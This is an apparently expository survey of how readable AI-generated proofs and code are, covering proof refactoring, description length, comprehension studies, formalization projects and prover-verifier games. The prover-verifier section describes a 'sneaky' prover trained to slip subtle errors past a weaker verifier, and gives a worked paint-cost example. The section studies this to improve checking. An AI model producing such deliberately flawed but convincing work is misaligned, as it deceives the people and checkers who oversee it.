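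When Gu and colleagues applied the model repeatedly, it shortened proofs of competition problems by an average of 87 percent. For the harder university-level problems in a collection called PutnamBench, the average was 57 percent. One proof went from 1,097 tokens to 76. About 28 percent of the shortened proofs ran at least 1.5 times as fast, though some ran more slowly.

Their token count ignores comments and the length of names, but the model can still lower it by replacing several informative steps with one call to an automatic procedure. The experiments measured length, running time and usefulness as training data, but not how well people understood the results. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) doesn't measure understanding either. It describes a search for better versions of 60 existing proofs, judged by source length, checking cost and compatibility with different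 versions of Lean.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, warn that rewarding brevity encourages golfing and that rewarding the number of lemmas encourages fake modularity, such as lemmas that only wrap other lemmas. Their system instead follows the steps of a human editor. It selects fragments of a proof, generalises them into lemmas, proves the lemmas and rebuilds the original proof around them. They compared it with a strong AI coding agent that had instructions for the same job:

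| Proofs | System | Words removed | Readability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 from the 2025 Putnam competition | Coding agent | 8.3 percent | 3.99 |
| | Proof-Refactor | 4.5 percent | 4.26 |
| 96 from PutnamBench | Coding agent | 4.0 percent | 3.67 |
| | Proof-Refactor | 6.5 percent | 4.18 |

A language model scored the proofs for readability. On the Putnam 2025 proofs, the system that removed fewer words scored higher, while on PutnamBench the higher-scoring proofs had lost more words. When people reviewed 28 of the problems, they agreed with the model about which version was better 75 percent of the time, so the scores are only a rough measure of readability.

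Asher and Pellegrino compared three human-written libraries, including Mathlib, with four that AI systems had written with little line-by-line review. Theorems in the AI-written libraries averaged between 0.81 and 3.22 `have` steps and similar claims, depending on the library, compared with between 0.21 and 0.64 in the human-written ones. The AI systems also marked 14 to 37 percent of their results as private, which prevents other files from using them, while people marked at most about 4 percent. Items that a library uses exactly once save nothing by the formula for savings, and they made up 61 percent of the text in Atlas, one of the AI-written libraries, compared with 31 percent in Mathlib.

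Some of this difference comes from the purpose of the work. Mathlib's community also maintains an archive of one-off proofs, which average 0.89 `have` steps and similar claims, about the same as the tidier AI-written libraries. But people rarely mark results in the archive as private, so purpose doesn't explain that habit. Asher and Pellegrino leave open whether any of their statistics match what reviewers mean by quality.

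### Which language to measure in

An output's length depends on the language it is written in. The golfed leap-year test would be longer in a language without the `&` operator, and the plain version could be a single word in a language with a built-in calendar. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin showed that the choice of language matters only up to a constant. Let $K_A(x)$ be the length of the shortest program in language $A$ that prints $x$. For any two general-purpose languages $A$ and $B$,

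$$K_A(x) \le K_B(x) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of a program in $A$ that runs programs written in $B$. The constant doesn't depend on $x$, so it becomes negligible as $x$ grows.

For anything a person might read, however, the constant can be larger than the description lengths themselves. Let $B$ be a language with Mathlib built in and $A$ one without it. The translating program then has to contain the substance of Mathlib's more than two million lines, while a typical proof in Mathlib has only a few lines. One could even design a language in which the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples has a one-symbol name.

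Measuring length after expanding every definition and lemma to Lean's primitive symbols seems neutral, but the resulting lengths are too large to be useful to a reader. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) compares the length of each item in Mathlib as written with its length after full expansion. The written length stays about the same however many layers of definitions lie beneath an item, but the expanded length roughly doubles with each layer. The longest item expands to about $10^{104}$ primitive terms.

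Aksenov and colleagues compare the way definitions and lemmas shorten mathematics to place notation. Writing 999 as a row of ones takes 999 symbols, but with extra symbols for ten and a hundred it takes 27. They prove that a few such abbreviations shorten expressions enormously when the order of symbols doesn't matter, but only slightly for arbitrary strings in which it does. Mathlib's figures fit the first case. They conclude that human mathematics is the small part of formal mathematics that nested definitions and lemmas can compress. But they tested this only on Mathlib, which people have been reorganising for years, so it is hard to tell how much of the compression comes from mathematics itself and how much from that editing.

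A more practical choice is to count symbols in a proof that may cite Mathlib. A proof is then short if it uses concepts that mathematicians have already found worth naming. This count is a better guide to readability for people who know those concepts, but it is no longer independent of people, because it contains information about their shared vocabulary. It contains very little about how to persuade or deceive them.

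Other versions of description length depend much more on people. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) points out that the shortest program is often unnatural and hard to extend. It instead measures description length by the probability a language model assigns to the code. If that probability is $p$, the length is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so code with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a length of 10 bits. Familiar-looking code scores well because the language model has learned what people write, and the measure is sensible only because of this.

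Some human vocabulary may nevertheless come from the subject itself. *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms* (2025) reports that compressing the structure of proofs in Metamath, another proof language, recovers theorems that people had already named. But people also wrote those proofs, so their habits could have influenced the result. A stronger test would compress proofs from a system like Ota and colleagues' logic prover, which learned from axioms alone.

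The structure of a library is also an imperfect guide to its concepts. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 8.4 million links between 308,129 items and found that how people classify the library often differs from its logical structure. The most central items in the network tended to be part of Lean's machinery rather than the most important mathematics. This is a problem for Aksenov and colleagues' proposal to find interesting results with a ranking method like the one Google developed for web pages.

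A restricted AI could avoid Mathlib by building its own library and measuring proof length relative to that library. Its proofs might then be very short, but a reader would have to learn the library first.

### Structured proofs in the classroom

Experiments on people are less favorable to these measures. In 1983 the mathematician Uri Leron proposed writing proofs in levels, with the main ideas at the top and each lower level filling in details of the one above. Many educators recommended the format, but *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2014) seems to have been the first study to test whether it helped readers.

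They recruited 300 advanced mathematics students at leading American universities and gave each one either an ordinary proof or a structured version. One proof used calculus to show that an equation has zero as its only solution. The other showed that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The students then answered questions without looking back at the proof. These are the percentages who answered correctly:

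| Question | Calculus, ordinary | Calculus, structured | Primes, ordinary | Primes, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a good summary | 63 | 76 | 67 | 74 |
| Transfer the ideas | 61 | 53 | 45 | 38 |
| Justify a step | 85 | 84 | 54 | 40 |
| Apply to an example or diagram | 69 | 78 | 91 | 63 |

Only two differences were statistically significant. Structure helped students recognise a summary of the calculus proof, but it made them worse at applying the proof about primes to examples. The first result could easily be chance, because it only just reached significance and was one of nine comparisons. The second difference is much larger. If understanding includes being able to use a proof elsewhere, structure did not improve it.

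Interviews with 18 other students suggest why. Fourteen complained that the structured proofs jumped around, so they had to remember a claim from one level while looking for its justification in another. Students also tended to like the summary at the top when they already knew the methods it mentioned, but when the methods were new, some could understand it only after reading the details. Fuller and colleagues note that students might do better with more practice or in a lecture.

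A designer could add a measure of how far each step is from the facts it uses. This too would be hard to optimise. *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah, 2026) cites a proof by Karol Pąk that improving legibility by this measure is NP-hard. Other kinds of structure may work better. Secondary-school students reasoned more accurately about geometric proofs when an interface organised the information around standard patterns in the diagrams.

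### Program code and rules

In a 2019 study, Simone Scalabrino and colleagues compared 121 measures of code, its documentation and the developer reading it. Fifty students and 13 professional developers provided 444 evaluations of how well they understood pieces of Java code. None of the measures, including those of length and complexity, captured how well the participants understood the code.

*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) describes a later reanalysis of the same data that found small but statistically significant correlations. It also tests a newer measure, Cognitive Complexity, which adds points when code is deeply nested or interrupts its normal flow. In pooled data from earlier experiments, higher scores went with longer reading times and worse ratings, but the results for correct answers were mixed. Counting obstacles to reading therefore seems to work somewhat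 better than many older measures, but mainly as a measure of reading effort.

Part of the trouble is that researchers measure understanding in different ways. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, Chaparro and co-workers, 2026) compares 14 common measures of comprehension with a ranking by experts. Five experienced engineers ranked eight short Java methods by difficulty, discussing their disagreements over three rounds, and 44 students then worked on the same methods to provide the measures. The time students took to predict a method's output matched the experts' ranking best. Students' ratings of difficulty matched it poorly, and measures based on syntax questions showed almost no relationship to it or one in the wrong direction. With only eight methods, these comparisons are rough, but they cast doubt on experiments that rely on ratings alone.

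The researchers kept all eight methods between 18 and 22 lines so that length would be roughly constant. The engineers still largely agreed on how they ranked the methods by difficulty, and line count could hardly explain that agreement. They all placed a method that checks project names among the two easiest, and one that calculates an angle from two coordinates among the hardest.

Lumsdaine and colleagues (2013) asked programmers to predict the output of ten short Python programs, each of which came in slightly different versions. Seemingly trivial changes in notation had large effects on speed and accuracy. Experience usually helped, but it hurt when a program differed from what experienced programmers expected. Programmers also find loops that count down slightly harder than loops that count up, although the two have the same structure. A measure that counts only symbols and structure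 cannot detect this, because the difference comes from what readers are used to.

Shorter rules don't reliably seem more plausible either. In five online experiments for *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of machine-learned rules, usually a shorter one and a longer one. Across thousands of responses, they found no strong preference for short rules and a weak preference for longer ones in some domains. A longer rule can seem better supported because it mentions more relevant facts. The experiments measured only how plausible the rules seemed and did not test whether people could apply them.

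### Which measures work, and for whom

Length is most useful for identifying outputs that are too long for anyone to read, such as a 200-terabyte proof. Shortening an argument from 151 steps to 10 can also make it possible to follow. Among outputs that a person could finish in an afternoon, length is a much weaker guide to which one they will understand. The experiment with the island game suggested that novices may still benefit from having less to hold in mind at once.

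Modularity depends more on what readers already know. An expert can treat a familiar lemma as a single step, while a student who doesn't know it has to look it up. Psychologists have similarly found that spelling out how the parts of an ordinary text connect helps readers who know little about the topic, but the benefit disappears or reverses for those who know more. The best way to divide a proof for a specialist may therefore be bad for a student.

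Description length can account for differences in what readers know if designers measure it relative to a library familiar to the intended readers. For a number theorist, the library might contain most of Mathlib's algebra, and for a first-year student, only a few pages. A restricted AI could use either library as a fixed list without observing any reader. The idea is plausible but largely untested, because the experiments on people compared formats, code metrics or rule lengths and did not match the library to the reader. A direct test would give people with different training several proofs of the same theorem, then ask them to rebuild the argument and use it on a new problem.

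## Machine readers in place of human readers

Testing proofs on people is slow, and training a system on the results would give it information about its readers. A program can read far faster, so several research groups have tried using one in place of the human reader. The program has to either spot mistakes in an output or learn something from it that helps with new problems.

### Prover–verifier games

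In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues proposed training two networks together: a prover that argues for an answer, and a weaker verifier that decides whether to accept the argument. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea at OpenAI to language models that solve grade-school maths problems. They call a prover checkable if it and its verifier meet two conditions:

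- The prover's solutions are always correct, and the verifier accepts them (completeness).
- The verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it (soundness).

Neural networks meet these conditions only approximately. To get close, Kirchner and colleagues had one language model play two roles. The helpful prover had to write correct solutions, and the "sneaky" prover had to write solutions with a subtle flaw that changed the answer. In the main experiment, the verifier was a much smaller model that had taken about a thousandth as much computing power to train. Each round had two phases:

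1. The verifier starts afresh and learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions by the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover also starts afresh. It writes many solutions in each role, and reinforcement learning makes the well-rewarded ones more likely.

Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

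The prover is meant to answer correctly in the helpful role and incorrectly in the sneaky role. Each new verifier trains on solutions that fooled the previous one, so the sneaky prover has to find better ways to fool it.

One of the sneaky prover's early solutions, to a problem about selling lemonade, rambles about the seller's relatives. A solution from a later round is much harder to fault. Two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. Since 1,150 ÷ 400 = 2.875, they need three gallons and pay $75 each. The sneaky prover gave the quotient as 3.25 but did every other step correctly, concluding that they need four gallons and pay $100 each.

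### Effects on human judges

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to give correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, used several approaches to each problem and became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors were slower and less accurate with this prover's solutions than with those the model wrote before training.

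Training against the small verifier worked better. The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end they judged them about as well as the untrained model's solutions, and the prover solved many more problems than that model. It still solved fewer than the prover trained for correctness alone, a loss of accuracy that researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two provers' accuracy at about 60 and 80 percent, respectively.

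When the verifier's training used only a ten-thousandth as much computing power as the prover's, the prover's solutions degenerated into repetition. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but people found them hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, though they could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause. They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, without assigning roles. The verifiers became harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions.

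The human results for the equal-sized verifier and for the version without roles are weak evidence, because they come from a pilot with ten contractors. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected their scores. Still, both results suggest that an output can become easier for a machine to check without becoming easier for people to check.

The main trial also tested only whether contractors could tell if a solution was right, which a person can do without understanding the argument well enough to rebuild it or use it elsewhere. Kirchner and colleagues describe their test as one of many ways to measure legibility.

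### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and a second make its working readable. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver for correctness, froze it, and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier without changing the answers. If the solver was wrong, a convincing translation lowered the translator's reward.

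On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the translator 56.9 percent, so translation lost almost no accuracy. A prover trained in the older way reached only 22.3 percent, but that comparison may overstate the new method's advantage because the older prover could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee noticed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they did not test them on people.

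Other work has moved towards formal guarantees. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the "self-proving models" of Amit and colleagues (2025), which must convince a fixed, hand-specified verifier that their answers are correct. The verifier queries the model about each answer and must be sound against every possible prover. Such a verifier needs no human text, but it guarantees only that answers are correct. A model can satisfy it with something as unreadable as a proof that only Lean's kernel has checked.

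### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Unlike the language models in these games, AlphaZero learned without any human data. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, many human chess concepts become readable in its internal activity at about the point in training when it rapidly learns openings. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

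They began with positions in which AlphaZero's search had compared several lines of play. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's internal activity after $t$ moves of the line it preferred, and $z_t^-$ its activity after $t$ moves of a worse line. Schut and colleagues looked for a vector $v$ with

$$v \cdot z_t^+ > v \cdot z_t^-$$

at every step. Such a vector picks out something that is more strongly present throughout the good plan than throughout the bad one. They found these vectors by convex optimisation, a type of problem that computers can solve reliably, and favoured vectors with few nonzero entries. The positions that score highest on $v$ then serve as examples of the concept.

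A concept vector found in this way may be an accident of the data or too complicated to teach. Schut and colleagues checked for this using an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in the example positions. They trained this student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the examples, then tested it on others. A concept passed if training on its examples helped the student more than training on unrelated positions did. This test removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

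To measure novelty, they ran positions from human games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network. For each set they computed the directions along which the network's activity varied most. Call these $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ for the human games and $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ for AlphaZero's. The novelty score compares how well the top $k$ directions from each set can reproduce the concept:

$$\min_{\beta} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i h_i \Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i a_i \Big\|^2$$

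A positive score means that AlphaZero's games account for the concept better than human games do.

Four grandmasters then tried to find AlphaZero's moves in puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Next they studied puzzles together with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. These are the percentages they solved:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
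| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 33 | 58 |
| 3 | 25 | 42 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 |

All four players improved, although they received only moves and no explanation in words. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), concludes that machines can discover and teach new knowledge "at the highest human level". That is encouraging for restricted AI, because AlphaZero had no information about the players. But the study had only four players, each solved only a small number of puzzles, and the smallest gain could easily be chance. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles.

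### Michie's ultra-strong learning

Donald Michie had proposed in 1988 that machines should be judged partly by what people learn from them. He distinguished three grades of machine learning:

- A weak learner makes better predictions as it receives more data.
- A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches it to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied the data alone.

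For thirty years nobody documented a test of the ultra-strong criterion. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, blamed the lack of a way to measure comprehension, and borrowed one from school reading tests. People study a program briefly and then answer questions about it. One of their examples, with the variables renamed, is

```
p(A,C) :- p1(A,B), p1(B,C).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
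p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
```

where `:-` means "if". Suppose that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother. Is `p(john,harry)` true? It is, because `p1` means "parent" and `p` means "grandparent". A computer runs the program in the same way whatever the names are, but people's comprehension depended on whether the names meant anything to them. A machine reader with no human data would have no reason to prefer "grandparent" to "p".

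In a second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues showed people examples of a relation between objects. The participants could not work out the relation themselves, but could apply it correctly after reading a definition learned by a program called Metagol. This was the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning.

Later experiments measured the effect of an explanation as a difference,

$$E = \text{mean score with the explanation} - \text{mean score without it}$$

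which can be negative, as it was for wins in three moves in the island game. Ai and colleagues think people did worse there because they absorbed only part of the rule. Participants' own descriptions of their strategies fit this account, since nobody gave a complete description of how to win in three moves. The rule was correct and worked perfectly well for the program that had learned it, so the program's success with the rule was no guide to its value for people.

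Breaking a skill into smaller lessons may help people learn it. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) examined the order in which people meet new concepts and found that a sequence of explanations helped them rediscover merge sort, a standard method for sorting lists. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that ultra-strong learning should be a central goal for AI systems that do research.

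### Explanations that language models rated highly

People wrote the explanation templates for the earlier experiments by hand. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used language models instead. A logic program learned how to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit, and language models turned its rules into English. Three models, including two that had written some of the explanations, then acted as judges.

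The skill was choosing a test that rules out as many faults as possible. If a test splits the possible faults into two groups, and the smaller group contains a fraction $p$ of them, the expected information in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If eight faults are equally likely, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one fault from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits.

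The judges scored the generated explanations above the older hand-made templates, including some that had helped people in earlier experiments. The researchers still had to choose among the high-scoring explanations themselves, because some ignored the structure of the circuit. They then compared 40 people who taught themselves, 62 who read generated explanations and 42 who read short texts by an expert. They tested everyone on circuits, a similar problem about blocked water pipes, and searching an ordered list.

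The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks. Among the 56 people who had performed best at the start, the expert's texts clearly helped with circuits, while the generated explanations did no better than self-teaching. This finding is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis of small groups. The judges had also used the expert's texts as reference answers, so their scores do not directly compare the two kinds of explanation. Even so, the high scores were not accompanied by better learning.

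Ai and colleagues blame length, since the generated explanations were wordy and the judges did not penalise this. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) found a similar weakness in language models that judged explanations of software failures. The models largely agreed with people about whether an explanation identified the cause and suggested a useful action. But they judged about 90 percent of the explanations brief enough, compared with 58 percent for people.

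Larger models may agree more closely with people, as *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) reports for explanations of product recommendations. But in that experiment, both people and models tended to rate longer explanations higher. A model could therefore predict human ratings accurately by rating longer explanations higher, without predicting what anyone would learn from them.

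### Where human data enters

Almost every machine reader in these experiments had learned from people. Kirchner and colleagues took their verifier from the GPT-4 family, which is trained on human writing, and tuned it further on human-written proofs and derivations. Training went similarly without the extra tuning, but the models still had their general training on text. They also instructed the helpful prover to maximise the user's understanding. The experiment shows that a small model trained on human writing can sometimes stand in for a hurried person, but not whether a verifier trained only on axioms could.

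The program that learned the island game had no human games to copy, but its designers supplied the idea of a "pair", two marks in a line with the third square empty. They also adjusted the wording of its explanations by hand. These choices gave the explanations a vocabulary that people could use.

AlphaZero's student network is the clearest case of a machine reader without human data, because it had learned only from the rules of chess and from self-play. Schut and colleagues used human games later, to measure novelty, and people took part only in the final trial. The grandmasters saw only concepts that the student had learned, so the trial did not test whether the student's success predicts theirs. Nobody knows whether they would have done worse with the 97.6 percent of concepts that the student failed to learn.

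It might not, because the student had nearly everything in common with its teacher except the last part of the training, and so might learn easily from examples that mean nothing to a person. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that teaching an AI may differ from teaching people. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts from its early layers with up to 85 percent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 percent. A student with similar deep layers could share concepts with its teacher that people lack.

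None of these experiments shows that a machine reader with no human data can predict human understanding. A direct test would teach grandmasters both concepts that the student had learned and concepts that it had failed to learn, without telling them which were which. If the grandmasters did better with the concepts the student had learned, developers could use such a student to train a restricted AI. The developers would use the grandmasters' scores to confirm that the method works, and would never need to give those scores to the AI.

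## What large formalization projects taught mathematicians

Lean's kernel also checks proofs without any human data, and mathematicians have spent years writing proofs for it and similar programs. In the largest projects, they already believed most of the theorems they formalized, so the extra certainty was often small. If the work also helped people understand the mathematics, there should be evidence of it, such as simpler proofs, new lemmas or theories, participants who can say what they learned, and later use by others. Corrected errors are weaker evidence, because fixing a small mistake makes a proof more reliable but not necessarily clearer.

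### Flyspeck's rewritten proof

*The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024) estimates that Flyspeck, the project that formalized the proof of the conjecture, took about 20 work-years. Hales divides formalizers into scribes, who copy a proof faithfully, and revisionists, who rebuild it, and he counts himself among the revisionists. Every week until shortly before the end of the project, he concluded that improving the mathematics would help more than formalizing the existing proof.

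The biggest change was to the first step, which cuts space into cells. The obvious method gives each ball all the points closer to its centre than to any other centre. In Kepler's packing, each ball then fills about 74 percent of its cell. But when 12 balls touch a central one in a certain arrangement, its cell is a regular dodecahedron, and the ball fills about 75.5 percent of it. Regular dodecahedra cannot fill space, so this doesn't contradict the conjecture, but it means the conjecture can't be proved by considering each such cell separately.

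The 1998 proof therefore used more complicated cells called decomposition stars. When Hales wrote out their definition carefully enough to formalize, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal published a different way to divide space. Hales rebuilt the proof around it, and the final text is about 300 pages long.

This is evidence of a simpler proof, with two reservations. Marchal's cells shortened the text that people read, but they added cases and lengthened the calculations, which nobody reads. Marchal had also been working towards his own proof, and Flyspeck only gave Hales a strong reason to adopt the idea. Hales also split the proof into largely independent sections, introduced a concept called a fan to describe how a graph sits in space, and wrote a book about the new version. As early as 2009, Hales, Harrison and colleagues described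 their aim as a "more transparent form" of the proof in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, which also listed errata in the original.

Flyspeck left less for others to use. Hales says that, apart from John Harrison's libraries and some separate tools for checking inequalities, the team stated most lemmas as narrowly as the project allowed. Some of the work also taught him little about geometry. To verify one algorithm, he had to prove things about his own old Java program after it had been translated into ML, then Isabelle, then HOL Light. He calls this "a very unpleasant experience".

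### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist, challenged users of proof assistants to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The theorem belongs to condensed mathematics, their programme for applying algebraic methods to the spaces studied in analysis. Scholze thought it might be his most important theorem, but he still had small doubts about the proof and suspected that nobody else had gone through the details.

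Johan Commelin, who led the work in Lean, had a different worry. He told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he might spend two years on the proof only to hear that everyone already knew the theorem, because Scholze had proved it. He therefore asked Scholze to say publicly why the check mattered. According to the Lean community's *lean liquid* repository, the team announced a formal proof of the hardest part on 28 May 2021 and finished the rest on 14 July 2022.

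Scholze wrote in June 2021, on Kevin Buzzard's blog, that the project had taught him what makes his own proof work. The theorem measures size in a way that produces non-convex shapes. A shape is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The shape

$$\sqrt{|x|} + \sqrt{|y|} \le 1$$

contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them, (½, ½), where the left side is about 1.41. Many standard tools of analysis fail for such shapes. Scholze's proof avoids this by replacing the real numbers with certain series that have whole-number coefficients, and he had not understood why that helped. To formalize the argument, the team needed a good deal of convex geometry, including a lemma about whole-number points in cones. Seeing this, Scholze realised that his proof turns a non-convex problem over the real numbers into a convex problem over the integers.

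The proof also became simpler. The original relied on Breen–Deligne resolutions, an algebraic construction that mathematicians knew existed but could not easily write down. Commelin found an explicit substitute that sufficed for this proof, so readers no longer need the harder construction.

This is the clearest case among these projects of formalization increasing understanding. Scholze had proposed the experiment and vouched for its importance, so he is not a neutral witness, but other mathematicians can judge the idea about convexity and Commelin's substitute for themselves.

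### Blueprints and the Freiman–Ruzsa project

The Liquid Tensor team organised its work with a blueprint, a version of the proof in ordinary mathematical language that is linked to the Lean code. Patrick Massot and others wrote the software. A typical project uses it like this:

1. The organisers break the proof into definitions and short lemmas, and note which earlier ones each lemma uses.
2. The software links every item to its formal statement and draws a graph of the connections, with colours to show what is finished.
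3. A volunteer picks a lemma and proves it in Lean. The proof may cite other lemmas that have a formal statement but no proof yet, because Lean accepts the word `sorry` as a temporary placeholder.
4. Lean checks the new proof. When no placeholder remains, the whole theorem has a proof.

The pieces of a large formalization project are sure to fit together because each depends only on the exact statements of the others. In slides for a talk at the Topos Institute (2022), Commelin lists as a benefit that contributors "don't need to understand the big picture".

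Terence Tao used the method in November 2023, just after he, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners had proved a form of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. Their theorem is about a set $A$ of equal-length strings of zeros and ones, added position by position without carrying. It shows that a set that grows only a little under addition is closely related to one that does not grow at all. Specifically, if $A + A$, the set of all sums of two members of $A$, has at most $K$ times as many members as $A$, then at most $2K^{12}$ shifted copies of some set $H$ cover $A$, where $H$ is no larger than $A$ and adding two members of $H$ always gives a member of $H$.

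Tao and a group of volunteers finished the formal proof in about three weeks. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how they shared the work. Tao posted lists of open tasks on a forum, volunteers claimed them in order of arrival, and Tao updated the lists by hand. The group spent much of the first few days deciding how to express Shannon entropy, the measure of information that the proof uses, in Lean.

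Jyun-Jie Liao later reduced the exponent from 12 to 11 and then to 9, and the project formalized these improvements too. When someone changes a constant in a formal proof, Lean marks every step that no longer works, which makes it easier to vary an argument. But Liao found the improvements by ordinary mathematics, so they aren't evidence that the formal proof led anyone to a new idea.

### Twenty-two million implications

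The Flyspeck, liquid vector spaces and Freiman–Ruzsa projects each started with an existing proof to formalize, but Tao's Equational Theories Project, which began in September 2024, did not. Its goal was to determine, for every ordered pair of the 4,694 simplest laws about the operation ◇, whether the first implies the second. More than 50 contributors had settled all 22,028,942 questions in Lean by 14 April 2025.

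Many answers follow from others, because if one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third. Bolan and colleagues report that only 10,657 of the more than 8 million true implications needed a direct proof, and automated provers could supply these very quickly. People can understand some of these proofs at a glance. For example, a law that sets $x$ equal to an expression without $x$, such as $x = y \diamond z$, forces all elements to be equal, since every $x$ equals the same thing. A much harder example is the law $x = (y \diamond x) \diamond ((x \diamond z) \diamond z)$, which also forces all elements to be equal. Every known proof of this had come from a computer, and contributors rewrote one so that a person could follow it.

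Nearly 14 million of the possible implications are false, and these needed counterexamples. One method tries operations of the form $x \diamond y = ax + by$. For instance, does $x \diamond y = y \diamond x$ imply $(x \diamond y) \diamond z = x \diamond (y \diamond z)$? Take $a = b = \tfrac12$, so that $x \diamond y$ is the average of $x$ and $y$. The order of the two numbers makes no difference to an average, but

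$$(0 \diamond 0) \diamond 4 = 0 \diamond 4 = 2, \qquad 0 \diamond (0 \diamond 4) = 0 \diamond 2 = 1$$

so the answer is no. A computer can run through many such operations, and a person can see why each one works.

No general method could refute about two dozen of the false implications, so people had to invent a construction for each. The hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. Contributors also found new algebraic structures, including one they call a weak central groupoid. Every finite weak central groupoid they have found has either $n^2$ or $2n^2$ elements for some whole number $n$, but nobody has proved that this always holds.

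The project therefore increased understanding mostly where automation had failed. Bolan and colleagues suspect that they lost something by using automated provers so early, because people might have found more interesting proofs of some of the implications. For one law, by contrast, they developed a sophisticated theory to show what it does not imply, and later found finite counterexamples that made the theory unnecessary. They write that they would not have found the theory if the counterexamples had turned up first.

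They also trained a small neural network on 5 percent of the answers. It predicted the rest with 99.6 percent accuracy, but its predictions came without proofs or explanations.

### Sphere packing in eight dimensions

Maryna Viazovska proved in 2016 that no packing of equal balls in eight-dimensional space is denser than one based on a grid of points called the $E_8$ lattice. That packing fills $\pi^4/384$ of the space, or about 25 percent. In late 2023 she met Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate on exchange in Lausanne. *The Sphere Packing Project*, a history by the project's maintainers in the Lean community, describes his idea of learning the mathematics from the person who discovered it, by formalizing it. They started in February 2024, and Viazovska wrote the first version of the blueprint.

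Her proof shows how well some arguments divide. The first half, due to Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, turns a question about balls into one about functions. Suppose that $f(x) \le 0$ whenever $x$ is at least 1 away from the origin, and that the Fourier transform $\hat f$, which describes $f$ as a mixture of waves, is positive at the origin and never negative. Let $\Lambda$ be a lattice whose points are at least 1 apart, with one point for every volume $v$ of space. Then

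$$f(0) \;\ge\; \sum_{x \in \Lambda} f(x) \;=\; \frac{1}{v} \sum_{y \in \Lambda^*} \hat f(y) \;\ge\; \frac{\hat f(0)}{v}$$

The first step drops terms that are zero or negative, and the last drops terms that are zero or positive. The equality in the middle is the Poisson summation formula, in which $\Lambda^*$ is a second lattice that depends on $\Lambda$. Balls of radius ½ around the points of $\Lambda$ fill a fraction $\mathrm{Vol}(B)/v$ of space, where $\mathrm{Vol}(B)$ is the volume of one ball, so this fraction is at most

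$$\mathrm{Vol}(B) \cdot \frac{f(0)}{\hat f(0)}$$

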